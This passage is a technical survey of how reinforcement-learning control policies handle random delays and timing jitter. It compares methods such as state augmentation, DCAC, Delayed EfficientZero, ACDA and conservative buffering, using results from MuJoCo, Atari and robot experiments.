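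A separate experiment varied the number of past commands while keeping the improved critic. At a delay of four steps, the score was 47.6 with no past commands, 77.7 with one and 84.3 with two. This is the evidence that isolates the effect of the hidden pending command, but the size of that effect is uncertain. In the main comparison, what appears to be the same setup without past commands scored 73.5, and adding them gained only 4.5 points. The scores in the separate experiment also have large uncertainties, mostly between 15 and 20 points.

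Adding more history sometimes lowered the score. With twelve past commands, the score at four steps of delay fell to 55.0, and the score without delay fell from 97.7 to 62.6. In theory, the policy needs only the commands issued within the delay. Wang and colleagues think redundant history may also explain why recurrent networks, which use the whole past, did poorly in their tests.

They also tried random delays from zero to a maximum, with observations always arriving in order. With a maximum of one step, standard soft actor-critic scored 62.5, compared with 40.3 for a constant delay of one step. The random delay is also shorter on average, so this does not mean that variation is harmless.

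In another variant, the simulator had a 30 per cent chance at each step of carrying out the previous command instead of the new one. This resembles an actuator that holds its previous command after a missed deadline. The score fell to 64.3 even without any other delay. But Wang and colleagues trained these policies for one million steps instead of two million, so shorter training may explain part of the drop.

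### Zero-shot tests at altered speed

The testing tool *deltatau-audit* reports much larger losses for policies that were not trained with the altered timing. One developer published the tool on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and also ran and reported the tests. The main example is a HalfCheetah policy trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The tool delays observations by one step or changes the simulator's speed, then reports the average return as a percentage of the return at normal timing.

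The speed settings are whole numbers, and a speed of 3 appears to mean that three simulator steps pass for each decision. The jitter test uses a speed of 2 ± 1, so the speed can only be 1, 2 or 3. In the "spike" test, the speed rises from 1 to 5 in the middle of an episode and then returns to 1. The table also includes results for CartPole, in which a policy balances a pole on a moving cart, from before and after training at random speeds.

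| Change in timing | HalfCheetah, fixed-speed training | CartPole, fixed-speed training | CartPole, random-speed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation delay of one step | 3.8 | 82 | 95 |
| Random speed, 2 ± 1 | 25.4 | 66 | 115 |
| Speed 1, then 5, then 1 | 90.9 | 23 | 62 |
| Constant speed of 5 | −9.3 | 12 | 49 |

A single step of delay eliminated almost all of the HalfCheetah policy's return but reduced the CartPole policy's by less than a fifth. A burst of high speed had the opposite pattern, reducing the CartPole policy's return more than the HalfCheetah policy's. Results for one disturbance or task are therefore a poor guide to results for another. Step length may be part of the reason, since a step lasts 50 ms in HalfCheetah and 20 ms in CartPole.

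These results also rule out an error in tracking elapsed time as the explanation for HalfCheetah, because the simulator supplies joint speeds directly and a standard PPO policy has no memory. It therefore has no internal estimate of elapsed time, so the tool's test that tampers with that estimate does not apply. The collapse under delay fits a hidden pending command and a missing stability margin equally well, because either one would produce the same endless oscillation in the robot example above.

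The jitter result, 25.4 per cent, combines the effects of slower and irregular control, because changing the speed from the nominal 1 to 2 ± 1 roughly doubles the average interval and makes it vary. A run at a constant speed of 2 would show how much of the loss comes from slower control alone. The tool can do this, but the published table on PyPI includes only the constant speed of 5. The timing shifts are also larger than the 10 or 15 per cent considered in the linear analyses in the first section, since an interval of three steps is 200 per cent longer than the nominal one. The tool draws the speeds at random, so its score is an average, not a worst case.

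The tool also gives each policy an overall deployment score. In the published CartPole results, the score rises from 0.23 to 0.62 after random-speed training, and both values match the lowest average among the realistic timing tests. The lowest average is a stricter measure than an average over all the tests. The developer says a policy with a good score is likely to survive real timing variation, but the published results include no robot trials to support this.

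The HalfCheetah policy may not represent well-trained policies, which usually earn several thousand in this task, because its return at normal timing was only about 990. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the jitter result is narrow, from 23.5 to 27.8 per cent, but it describes the spread between episodes of one policy. A second training run could produce a policy with quite different tolerance. The documentation also includes a sample report beneath a HalfCheetah command in which the one-step delay does not reduce the return, but this report may come from another task, since its other figures look more like those for CartPole.

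After training at random speeds, the CartPole policy earned 115 per cent of its baseline return under jitter. Without absolute returns, one cannot tell whether this training made the policy better under jitter or merely worse at the normal speed. The improvement also does not show what caused the original problem, since retraining may have changed how abruptly the policy acts and how much margin it has, among other things.

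### A robot in flight without control

A much longer interruption can do less damage if it comes at a harmless moment. In *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping in Lunar Gravity*, Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to make a 15.6 kg four-legged robot jump to a chosen point in lunar gravity. The policy sends target positions to the joints 50 times a second. During training they varied the robot's mass, the ground's friction and slope, and the jump, but they list no variation in timing. In simulation, they froze the control updates while the robot was in flight to imitate a computer failure and restart.

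| Length of the freeze | Updates missed | Crashes on flat ground | Crashes on slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| 0.2 s | 10 | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 s | 25 | 11.3% | 15.6% |
| 1.0 s | 50 | 16.7% | 20.3% |

Ten missed updates in a row barely changed the crash rate. Fifty in a row more than doubled the crash rate on flat ground, but five out of six jumps there still ended without a crash.

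The physics of the jump probably explains much of this tolerance. Without air, the legs cannot change the path of the robot's centre of mass between take-off and landing. They can only turn the body and prepare for the impact. The lowest jump that Müller and colleagues trained for rises 0.8 m, which in lunar gravity gives a flight of about two seconds, so a one-second freeze can end well before touchdown. The same freeze could be much worse during the push-off, when the legs determine the whole trajectory, but these crash rates do not cover that case. A timing adversary would time the freeze for the push-off or the last moments before landing.

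The design of the policy may have helped too. Müller and colleagues left out recurrent networks and separate estimators because these could fail after a temporary loss of computing. The policy instead receives the time since the start of the jump and the last eight readings of the body's rotation. This is consistent with the idea that memory makes a policy fragile, but they did not interrupt a recurrent policy in the same way for comparison.

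### A hundredfold change in the time step

Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, found almost no sensitivity to the time step. They trained neural-network policies on a plant with two state variables and two commands. The plant follows a linear law plus an uncertain term, which a second neural network represents. The policy has to keep a quadratic cost low even when an adversary chooses the most harmful form of that term. They tested the trained policies at five time steps between 0.0005 and 0.05.

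In Veeravalli and colleagues' main adversarial test, the cost of the best policy was 0.410 at the shortest step and 0.420 at the longest. The cost rose by no more than about 4 per cent for any of the 14 training methods they compared. In a further experiment, which selected the best of 25 policies, one method's cost rose from 0.193 to 0.224. They attribute the small increases to their definition of the cost, which includes a final penalty proportional to the step. Apart from this, they found that the step at test time had only limited effects.

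This seems to contradict the HalfCheetah result, but the two tests differ. Veeravalli and colleagues kept the time step constant throughout each run and describe no late commands. Their adversary changes how the plant moves and does not control the timing. The experiment is evidence that a policy can tolerate an unfamiliar but steady period. It does not test jitter or delay, and Zhang's loop in the previous section shows that a loop that tolerates steady periods may not tolerate a mixture of them.

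All five steps may also be short compared with the motion of the plant. In the one-state loop from the previous section, one interval of 0.05 seconds multiplies x by 0.897, and a hundred intervals of 0.0005 seconds, which cover the same time, multiply it by almost the same factor, 0.905. But lengthening the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 seconds makes the stable loop unstable. A threefold change can therefore do far more harm than a hundredfold one if the sampling is already slow. HalfCheetah, whose 50 ms step the tests stretch to 100, 150 or 250 ms, may well be in the slow range.

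The two-variable task is also less demanding in other respects. Its quadratic cost penalises large commands as well as large errors, which discourages jumps between extremes. The plant also has no contacts, whereas a running body strikes the ground repeatedly, so a small timing error can determine whether a foot lands or misses. One could separate these explanations by running a single HalfCheetah policy at a range of constant steps and then varying only the spread of the intervals around a fixed average, but none of the tests in this section does this.

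Although the trained policies were insensitive to the time step, the choice of training algorithm made a large difference in the same experiments. At the shortest step, the adversarial cost was 0.974 for the conventional discrete-time algorithm and 0.410 for a closely related one that treats time as continuous. Veeravalli and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more accurate account of what happens between steps.

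### Learning at small time steps

A policy is fragile in deployment if it performs poorly at timing it did not encounter in training. This does not indicate how well the algorithm learns. Fragility in learning means that the algorithm fails to find a good policy at a given timing even when one exists, which can occur when training and deployment have the same period.

The best-known example is the breakdown of deep Q-learning at small steps, mentioned in the first section. In 2019 Tallec and colleagues, who built on work by Leemon Baird from 1994, proved why it happens. Q-learning picks the action with the highest Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If r(s,a) is the reward per second and V(s) the value of following the policy from the start, then for a step of length h

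Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a)h + γ^h V_h(s').

The next state s' differs from s by roughly F(s,a)h, where F is the speed at which the state changes. If V is smooth, V_h(s') therefore differs from V_h(s) by an amount proportional to h. The reward term is also proportional to h, and γ^h approaches 1. Together these give

Q_h(s,a) = V_h(s) + O(h)

for every action, where O(h) stands for a term that shrinks at least in proportion to h. In the limit all actions have the same value, and Q no longer shows which is best.

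Suppose one action is better than another by 10 units of reward per second, and the network estimates Q with an error of about 0.1. At a step of 0.1 seconds, their Q-values differ by 1, so the network usually ranks them correctly. At a step of 0.001 seconds, they differ by only 0.01, so the ranking depends mostly on the error.

Exploration also works poorly when the time steps are very short. A common method takes a random action with a small probability at each step. With very short steps, these random actions follow one another so quickly that their effects average out, and the system moves almost as if there were no randomness. The learner therefore gets little experience of anything beyond its current behavior.

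To remedy this, Tallec and colleagues learned the value V separately from a rescaled advantage A = (Q − V)/h, which keeps a useful size as h shrinks. They also made the learning rates proportional to h and used exploration noise that persists from one step to the next. The method worked over a wide range of time steps in the Pendulum, BipedalWalker and Ant tasks, while the standard algorithm for continuous actions got worse at small steps in Ant and HalfCheetah. In HalfCheetah, the new method's performance still depended on the time step. Tallec and colleagues suggested that the simulated body can settle into different ways of moving, such as on its head or its back, so that the value jumps between neighbouring states and the smoothness assumption fails. They did not study PPO or similar algorithms, so their result does not explain the failures of the PPO policies above.

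Later work moved from the failure of one family of algorithms to how to set up learning for a chosen or varying time step. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues analyzed the trade-off between bias and variance as the step changes, and Farrahi and Mahmood published guidelines for adjusting an algorithm's parameters to the step. De Asis and Sutton (2024) cite both papers, then correct a smaller flaw that matters only when intervals vary.

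The usual discrete-time return gives the first reward full weight, although in real time this reward arrives only at the end of the interval. With constant intervals this multiplies every return by the same factor and is harmless. With irregular intervals it treats a reward after one second like a reward after 40 ms. De Asis and Sutton start the discounting earlier:

G = γ^(Δ₁) R₁Δ₁ + γ^(Δ₁+Δ₂) R₂Δ₂ + …

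Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the lengths of successive intervals, and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards observed at their ends. In the servo experiments, γ was 0.25 per second. The correction therefore weights a reward after 40 ms by about 0.95 and a reward after one second by 0.25, so an action gets less credit for what happens during a long communication failure.

The two versions of the return were compared in 100 training runs of 25 simulated minutes each, with intervals that varied at random. When both had well-chosen learning rates, the corrected version never did worse and sometimes did significantly better, especially at longer average intervals. In smaller experiments, the rare intervals of about one second did not change these conclusions.

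The correction improves learning under irregular timing, and the method of Tallec and colleagues makes learning less dependent on the time step. Neither bounds the behavior of a trained policy under timing that was absent from its training.

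## Training with random delays

If late commands are likely in deployment, a designer can include them in training. The simulator delays readings and commands at random, and the algorithm searches for a policy that achieves a high return despite the delays. This is a form of domain randomisation, which varies properties of the simulator during training so that the policy tolerates variation in deployment. Training with random delays works much better when the policy's input includes the earlier commands that have not yet taken effect.

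### State augmentation

As in the first section's robot example, the Markov property fails under delay unless the state includes every command that has not yet taken effect. With a constant delay of d steps, the newest reading available at step t is s_(t−d), and the policy has issued d commands since. State augmentation adds all of them to what the policy observes:

y_t = (s_(t−d), a_(t−d), …, a_(t−1)).

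Suppose the policy issues a_t. The plant's next state, s_(t−d+1), depends only on s_(t−d) and a_(t−d), which are both part of y_t. The list of commands then drops a_(t−d) and adds a_t at the end. The next augmented state therefore depends only on y_t and a_t, as the Markov property requires. The policy does not see the present state s_t, but y_t determines the probabilities of the possible present states and hence the expected reward. Any standard algorithm can learn from these augmented states. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, credit papers from 1992 and 2003 with showing that the best policy for the augmented problem is also the best for the original delayed one.

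If the plant has n state variables and m command variables, a policy with d pending commands has n + d·m inputs. HalfCheetah has 17 state variables and 6 command variables, so the number of inputs rises from 17 without delay to 47 with a delay of 5 steps and 137 with a delay of 20. Humanoid, a simulated human body, has 376 state variables and 17 command variables, so the number of inputs rises from 376 to 716 with a delay of 20 steps. Neural networks can handle inputs of this size, but the number of possible augmented states grows much faster. In a game with 6 possible commands, 25 pending commands can form 6²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁹) combinations for each state reading. The policy has to learn what each combination implies about the state in which its next command will take effect.

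The policy's own computation adds to d. If each layer of a network takes 5 ms, a reading takes 20 ms to pass through four layers and 40 ms to pass through eight. Hardware that runs all layers in parallel, each on a different reading, can still issue a command every 5 ms, but the network then has to account for one pending command per layer. A deeper network can represent a better policy, but it acts on older information. The 2025 paper *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* studies this trade-off.

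When delays vary, the policy also needs the age of its reading. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2020) separates the observation delay, the time a reading takes to reach the policy, from the action delay, the time a command takes to reach the plant. Its augmented state contains the latest reading, the last K commands and the two delays, where K is the largest possible total delay in steps. The delays indicate which of the K commands the reading already reflects. For HalfCheetah with K = 5, the policy has 49 inputs.

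Ramstedt and colleagues found that at a constant delay of one step, soft actor-critic learned with the augmented inputs but stayed close to random behaviour without them. Wang and colleagues' unaugmented baseline lost less performance at that delay, so the size of the loss probably depends on the task and the implementation.

### Rewriting stored experience

Augmentation makes the problem solvable in principle, but learning is slow because the reward for a command arrives several steps later. Ramstedt and colleagues address this with the Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic (DCAC), a modification of soft actor-critic.

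Soft actor-critic stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly, so much of its data comes from older versions of the policy. With augmentation, the stored states contain commands that the current policy might not choose. DCAC replaces these with commands from the current policy. It runs the current policy on a stored augmented state and writes the resulting command into the list of commands in the next stored state. It then runs the policy on that edited state, writes the new command into the state after it, and so on.

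The recorded readings and rewards remain valid as long as none of the new commands could have influenced them. The algorithm therefore stops before the first reading that a new command could have influenced. The t-th reading after the start remains valid if its total delay is at least t steps. In the paper's illustration, an object moves along a line. The old policy always moved it left, and the current one always moves it right. Because of the delays, the first new command could not have influenced the next two readings, so DCAC can change the stored left commands to right commands and keep the recorded positions.

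Ramstedt and colleagues prove that the edited fragment has the same distribution as one collected by the current policy. DCAC can then add up the fragment's n recorded rewards and use the critic's estimate only for what comes afterwards, which multiplies the critic's bias by γⁿ. With their γ of 0.99 and a delay of five steps, the factor is 0.95, a small reduction. The greater benefit is probably that the algorithm connects a command to rewards five steps later without passing the information back one step at a time.

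One test of DCAC used MuJoCo tasks with a time step of 20 ms and delays measured on a WiFi link between a computer and a flying robot. Another drew the observation delay uniformly from 0 to 2 steps and the action delay uniformly from 1 to 3. The baselines were soft actor-critic with the same augmented inputs and an earlier algorithm designed for a delay of exactly one step. Under the WiFi delays, DCAC did clearly better than both and was the only one to make real progress on HalfCheetah. None of the three learned Ant.

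The WiFi data included delays of up to a second, or 50 steps. Newer information nearly always arrived before anything delayed by more than 80 ms, so Ramstedt and colleagues capped delays at a maximum, which they describe as a design choice, and saw no effect on performance. The designer needs a separate procedure if more than K overdue readings arrive in a row, but the researchers consider this unlikely and did not test it.

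DCAC's advantage does not extend to long delays. When Lee and colleagues tested it on HalfCheetah, it scored 2,562 with delays drawn uniformly from 1 to 5 steps, 1,825 with 1 to 10 steps and 861 with 1 to 20 steps. Soft actor-critic scored 8,608 without any delay.

### Searching ahead with a learned model

A policy can also use the pending commands to predict the state the system will be in when its new command takes effect, and then choose a command for that state. *Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay* (Valensi, Derman and colleagues, 2024) does this with Delayed EfficientZero (DEZ), which extends a game-playing algorithm that learns a model of the game and searches through possible moves.

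At each step, DEZ observes the state and the delay z of its new command. It determines which earlier commands will run during the next z steps and feeds them in order through the learned model to predict the state z steps ahead. It then selects the new command by tree search from that predicted state. After the episode, DEZ pairs each stored state with the command that ran there, so it can train almost as if there were no delay.

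The environment always uses the most recently issued command that is available, so some commands may never run. In one of the paper's examples, the commands issued at steps 0 to 4 have delays of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3 steps, so they become available at steps 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7. The first and fourth commands never run, because a newer command becomes available at the same step as each of them.

Valensi and colleagues prove that if the policy observes the delays, it does not need to remember the whole history. Some policy that uses only the state at the moment of decision does equally well, though its rule may change over time. The algorithm therefore has far fewer policies to consider. But the theorem requires the policy to know, before it sends a command, how long that command will take. Valensi and colleagues justify this assumption by citing communication networks that can control delay by adjusting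 transmission power. On a shared processor, an interruption may begin after the policy has issued its command, so the policy may not know the delay in advance.

DEZ was trained on 15 Atari games with about 130,000 interactions per run. The delay started at its maximum, M, which was set to 5, 15 or 25 steps. At each later step it rose or fell by one, each with probability 0.2, and otherwise stayed the same, within the limits of 0 and M. The baselines were the original EfficientZero, which ignores delay, and Delayed-Q, an earlier algorithm for constant delays. DEZ had the highest average score in 42 of the 45 combinations of game and maximum delay. The table gives results for three of the games.

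| Game | Maximum delay | EfficientZero | Delayed-Q | DEZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 5 | 4,814 | 492 | 11,799 |
| Hero | 25 | 1,888 | 619 | 8,127 |
| Asterix | 5 | 507 | 268 | 6,536 |
| Asterix | 25 | 233 | 235 | 636 |
| Time Pilot | 5 | 2,305 | 1,530 | 1,426 |
| Time Pilot | 25 | 2,406 | 2,524 | 1,931 |

Delayed-Q was at a disadvantage here, because its developers had trained it on a million samples. How much a longer delay lowers the score depends strongly on the game. Between the shortest and longest maximum delays, DEZ lost 90 per cent of its score in Asterix and less than a third in Hero.

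The random walk spends equal time at every value in the long run, so the average delay is only half of M. The delay also changes slowly, taking at least 25 steps to rise from 0 to 25, and the policy can observe the increase. Training therefore never includes a sudden interruption that delays the next command by 25 steps. Valensi and colleagues suggest that when the delay is unknown, a policy could simulate several possible delays and choose its command according to the worst of them, but they leave this to future work.

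### A command for every possible delay

Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, assume instead that the policy cannot know when its command will arrive. The policy therefore sends a matrix of candidate commands, and a small program next to the plant picks the one that suits the actual arrival time. Their algorithm is Actor-Critic with Delay Adaptation (ACDA).

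Each row of the matrix belongs to one possible delay. If the matrix arrives three steps after the reading, the program at the plant takes the third row and applies its first command. If no newer matrix arrives in the next step, it applies the second command, then the third, and it repeats the last one if the row runs out. It discards a matrix that arrives after a newer one or with a delay longer than the last row covers. With every reading, it also sends which row it is using and how late that row was, so the policy receives information about delays after they occur.

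To fill in a row, the policy has to predict the state in which the row's command will act, which depends on the commands that will run before it. Several earlier matrices may still be in transit, with unknown arrival times. For the row that assumes a delay of k steps, ACDA assumes that all the earlier matrices also take k steps. This is exact when the delay is constant and usually a good approximation when the delay changes slowly. A learned model then turns the last reading and the assumed commands into a summary of the states the plant might be in, and the policy uses that summary to choose a command.

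Wikman and colleagues trained ACDA on five MuJoCo tasks for a million steps with three kinds of delay. The first imitates an overloaded network. Its delay is normally 1 or 2 steps, but each step has a 1 in 125 chance of starting an overload, which lasts 20 steps on average and raises the delay to between 22 and 24 steps. The second imitates packets waiting in a queue, and its delays have no upper limit. The third replays, in their original order, 100,000 delays that the team recorded at 8 ms intervals over a busy library's WiFi. These delays had a median of 1 step, an average of 2.8 and a maximum of 49.

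They added random noise, at 5 per cent of the command range, to every command. Without the noise, these tasks are deterministic, so a policy with a perfect model could predict the future exactly and lose nothing through delay. They illustrate the effect of delay on a random task with a coin toss. A player who sees the coin can name its face every time, but one who has to answer a toss in advance is right only half the time, whatever the strategy.

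The main baselines were BPQL and VDPO, two algorithms for constant delays, and soft actor-critic. To make the delay constant, the program at the plant held each command until an assumed maximum delay had passed. The table compares ACDA with the best of these buffered baselines. Each score is the highest of 100 ten-episode evaluations during training, so the scores are all somewhat optimistic.

| Task | Overload: ACDA | Overload: buffered | Queue: ACDA | Queue: buffered | Library: ACDA | Library: buffered |
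|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,113 | 2,692 | 2,898 | 3,074 | 4,381 | 2,423 |
| Humanoid | 4,609 | 585 | 5,806 | 5,435 | 5,606 | 1,008 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,984 | 4,320 | 5,898 | 4,661 | 8,369 | 4,159 |
| Hopper | 2,095 | 1,329 | 3,123 | 3,036 | 3,203 | 2,825 |
| Walker2d | 3,864 | 1,216 | 4,562 | 3,548 | 4,425 | 2,696 |

Wikman and colleagues also tested DCAC, which scored below 1,100 in all 15 of these cases. ACDA lost only on Ant with queue delays, which fluctuate more and so fit its guess less well. Its lead over the buffered methods also depends on the maximum delay those methods assume. When the researchers also tested the buffered methods with shorter assumed delays and counted the best result, ACDA still came first in 15 of 25 combinations of task and delay process.

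An average return can hide a wide spread between episodes. On Hopper with overloads, ACDA's average return was 2,095, with a standard deviation across episodes of 944, nearly half the average. Some episodes therefore had returns far below the average, even though ACDA had trained on the same delay process.

### Weighting the value by delay probabilities

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Delay Distributions*, make the delay probabilities part of the value estimate instead of using augmentation. They argue that real delays follow stable statistical patterns. On a WiFi link between a drone and its base station, they took ten sets of 1,000 measurements, and the distribution looked similar each time. Round trips took up to about 10 ms, or roughly 80 to 200 ms when the drone also had to take a photograph.

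Their algorithm is called D2AC, for delay-aware distributional actor-critic. If a command has probability p_i of taking effect after i steps, D2AC estimates its value as

Z(s_t, a_t) = Σᵢ p_i [r_(t+i) + γ Z(s_(t+i+1), a_(t+i+1))],

where the sum runs from i = 1 to a maximum delay. It therefore credits the command with the rewards at every step where it might take effect, weighted by the probability of that delay. When readings are late too, a second sum covers their delays. Z is a probability distribution over returns, which D2AC approximates by a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation. Yu and colleagues report significantly higher returns than earlier delay-aware methods on MuJoCo tasks under several delay distributions.

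Yu and colleagues treat any delay whose probability is below a set threshold as negligible, so the maximum delay in the sum is not the longest that can happen. The weights p_i also do not depend on the previous delay, so the formula does not represent an overload in which one long delay makes the next more likely. Estimating a whole distribution of returns does not restore this information.

### Why rare runs barely affect training

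DCAC, DEZ, ACDA and D2AC give the policy different information about delays, but all four train it to maximize the average objective R_avg(π) from the first section.

Suppose a robot that runs at 50 Hz can cope with up to four long delays in a row but falls over after five. In training, each step has a long delay with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The probability that five long delays in a row begin at a given step is

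0.05⁵ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷.

In a million training steps, this happens about 0.3 times on average, and about three out of four training runs of that length never contain such a sequence. In operation, a million steps take 5.6 hours, so the sequence occurs about once every 18 hours. In a fleet of a hundred robots, one would fall about every 11 minutes.

Even if the algorithm could calculate the averages exactly, the objective would barely penalise these falls. The fatal sequence occurs in about 0.03 per cent of 1,000-step episodes, so even if a fall reduced an episode's return to zero, the average would drop by no more than about 0.03 per cent. A slightly more aggressive policy with a 0.1 per cent higher return in ordinary episodes would therefore have the higher average, and training would select it.

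Real delays may also be much less independent. If another program occupies the processor for 100 ms, it delays five consecutive 20 ms steps at once. Suppose long delays still make up 5 per cent of all steps but come in overloads that last 20 steps on average, ending with probability 0.05 at each step. The probability that a given step begins five long delays in a row is then

0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.041,

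about 130,000 times higher than before. A designer who measured only how often long delays occur could not tell the two cases apart.

Training on correlated delays helps a policy handle the kinds of correlation it saw in training. In Wikman and colleagues' overload process, a new overload begins about every 145 steps, so a million training steps include nearly 7,000 of them, and a policy that failed in each one would perform poorly on average. The recorded WiFi delays serve the same purpose. But the next library may have longer interruptions, or the same ones in a different order. Minimax training, in which an adversary chooses the disturbance, changes the objective from average to worst-case performance.

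### Buffering to the maximum delay

Lee and colleagues propose a simple way to remove the difference between average and worst-case delay. Their "conservative agent" waits until the maximum delay has passed before using a reading. If the maximum is 5 steps and a reading arrives after 2, the agent holds it for 3 more. Every reading is then exactly 5 steps old when the policy uses it, so an algorithm for constant delays can learn the task without modification.

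Enforcing a constant delay is safer than assuming one, as the small robot from the earlier sections shows. The robot moves by 0.02u in each 20 ms step under the command u. Suppose its controller is designed for commands that take one step to arrive, so it predicts the next position from the pending command and issues u = −50 × (predicted position). If the robot starts at 1 with its motor off, the controller issues −50 and then 0, which takes the robot to the target if both commands arrive on time.

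If the delay can vary between one and two steps and the motor uses the newest command that has arrived, a timing adversary can stop the robot from ever moving by alternating delays of two steps and one. The adversary delays the −50 by an extra step, so it arrives together with the 0 that followed it, and the motor uses the 0. The robot is still at 1, so the controller issues −50 again, and the adversary delays that command too. A constant delay of two steps is worse, because the robot swings back and forth and its error eventually grows by about 32 per cent per step.

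If each command were independently late with probability 0.05, the first attempt would succeed 90 per cent of the time. The probability of the alternating pattern blocking ten attempts in a row would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, so random tests would almost certainly never find it.

ACDA's guess about earlier commands can fail in the same way. Suppose an idealised policy fills each row with the command that takes the predicted position to zero. When it fills the row for a one-step delay, it predicts the position as if the previous matrix had also taken one step, but under the alternating delays that matrix always takes two. The policy would therefore predict that the robot is at the target, choose 0, and leave the robot at 1. A trained network might behave differently, but its training objective does not rule out this failure.

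With buffering, the motor holds every command until two steps after the reading, and a controller for a two-step delay accounts for both pending commands. The robot then reaches the target in three steps under every sequence of one- and two-step delays. The sequence no longer affects the outcome, so R(π,θ) is the same for every permitted θ, and the average and worst cases are equal.

Lee and colleagues state the equivalence for any distribution of delays between one step and a known, finite maximum. The equivalence does not depend on the probabilities, so it also covers an adversary that chooses every delay within that range. It does not cover readings that are lost or delayed beyond the maximum.

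The conservative agent also holds back readings rather than commands. This evens out all variation in delay before the policy makes its decision, but if computing or transmitting the command then takes a varying time, the command will still reach the motor at irregular moments. Lee and colleagues consider only observation delays because, they argue, the total delay is what matters. That argument works when the total is constant, but an agent that does not know how late its command will be cannot compensate by adjusting how long it holds the reading. Wikman and colleagues buffered commands at the plant for their baselines, which covers the whole delay. This is a form of logical execution time in which each command is applied at a fixed moment several steps later.

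Lee and colleagues combined the conservative agent with BPQL and drew the delays uniformly between 1 step and a maximum of 5, 10 or 20. They also trained ordinary BPQL with a constant delay equal to each maximum, which should give the same result. The table shows average returns over five training runs of a million steps each, with a maximum delay of 10 steps. Delayed-SAC is a baseline that predicts the missing states with a learned model.

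| Task | Conservative agent, random delay | BPQL, constant delay of 10 | Delayed-SAC | DCAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,745 | 2,832 | 967 | 343 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,810 | 4,282 | 2,564 | 1,825 |
| Hopper | 2,301 | 2,129 | 1,878 | 1,262 |
| Walker2d | 2,122 | 2,332 | 1,265 | 1,493 |
| Humanoid | 2,821 | 2,892 | 290 | 1,024 |
| Inverted pendulum | 937 | 935 | 948 | 5 |

The first two columns are close, as expected from the equivalence. The remaining differences go in both directions and are probably due to chance in training. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and soft actor-critic without delay scores 1, the conservative agent averaged 0.91 with a maximum delay of 5 steps and 0.81 with a maximum of 10, much higher than the other methods for random delays.

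Wikman and colleagues object that buffering delays every command by the longest delay, even if most would have arrived almost immediately. In their overload process, the average delay is about 4 steps and the maximum is 24, so buffering makes the average command six times as late. Lee and colleagues' own results on the inverted pendulum show this drawback. With a maximum delay of 20 steps, or 0.8 seconds, the conservative agent scored 567 and Delayed-SAC scored 934.

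Performance may also fall abruptly as the delay increases. When Wikman and colleagues trained BPQL at different constant delays, its return on HalfCheetah fell from 7,121 at 3 steps to 5,400 at 6, and then only to 4,517 at 24. On Humanoid, with half as much noise in the commands, it remained above 5,200 up to 15 steps and dropped to 1,692 at 18. A designer who adds a few steps to the bound for safety could lose most of the performance.

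A shorter bound is therefore attractive, but delays can exceed it. For the library WiFi, Wikman and colleagues buffered their baselines to the 99th percentile, 16 steps, and treated the maximum of 49 as an outlier. Up to 1 per cent of the delays then exceeded the assumed bound, and since long delays came in clusters, one such delay made another more likely. The queue process has no maximum delay, so its delays could also exceed the assumed bound of 16 steps. In both cases, the buffered scores are averages too.

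The bound of 24 steps does hold in the overload process, which allows a more direct comparison. On Ant, the best buffered policy scored 2,692. Apart from statistical error, it would earn the same under any sequence of delays up to 24 steps, including one an adversary chose. ACDA scored 4,113, but only for overloads with the frequency and length it trained on. Its return under the worst permitted sequence could be higher or lower than 2,692, and Wikman and colleagues did not search for that sequence.

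ACDA's matrix can reproduce buffering if the same command is placed so that it runs at the same moment whatever the delay. The best policy that uses such a matrix can therefore do at least as well in the worst case as the best buffered policy. Finding that policy would require training for the worst case, but ACDA trains for the average.

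## Evidence from robots and measured execution times

The algorithms in the previous section learned and ran in simulators, though some of the delays were recorded on real networks. Far fewer experiments have altered the timing of a learned policy on a physical robot.

### Giving the policy its own timing

In *Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays*, an early experiment of this kind, Sandha, Garcia and colleagues (2020) first measured how much timing varies. On a DeepRacer, a 1/18-scale autonomous car with a camera, the driving network took 15 to 20 ms on the graphics processor and up to 34 ms on the main processor. The camera, set to 30 frames per second, delivered images 20 to 45 ms apart. On a USB accelerator, running other networks at the same time raised one network's inference time from about 2 ms to 16 ms. On a microcontroller running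 a single network, inference time varied by only a few microseconds between runs, which suggests that sharing the hardware causes much of the variation.

They then trained PPO policies for HalfCheetah and Ant in PyBullet, a simulator that advances 4.12 ms per step in these tasks. Each episode had its own delay, between 0 and 41.2 ms. The interval between readings equalled the delay or one simulator step, whichever was longer, and both values could shift by one step between decisions. One group of policies trained under this random timing, which is ordinary domain randomisation. A second group trained the same way but also received the delay and the interval as inputs.

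HalfCheetah policies trained at a fixed 4.12 ms interval without delay stopped working at delays of 8.24 ms or more. The interval grew with the delay, so this test cannot separate their effects. Domain randomisation produced policies that could run under varied timing, with a best average training reward of 857. The two extra inputs raised that to 1,199.

The small robot from earlier sections shows why randomisation alone is not enough. Its position after an interval h is x + hu. Suppose h is 10 ms in half of the episodes and 40 ms in the others. A policy that receives h can command u = −x/h and remove the error in one step. A policy with neither h nor memory must use one rule for both cases. The proportional rule with the smallest mean squared error is about u = −29x, which leaves 71 per cent of the error after a short interval and overshoots by 18 per cent after a long one. More training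 cannot improve on this compromise, because the right command depends on h and the policy cannot observe it.

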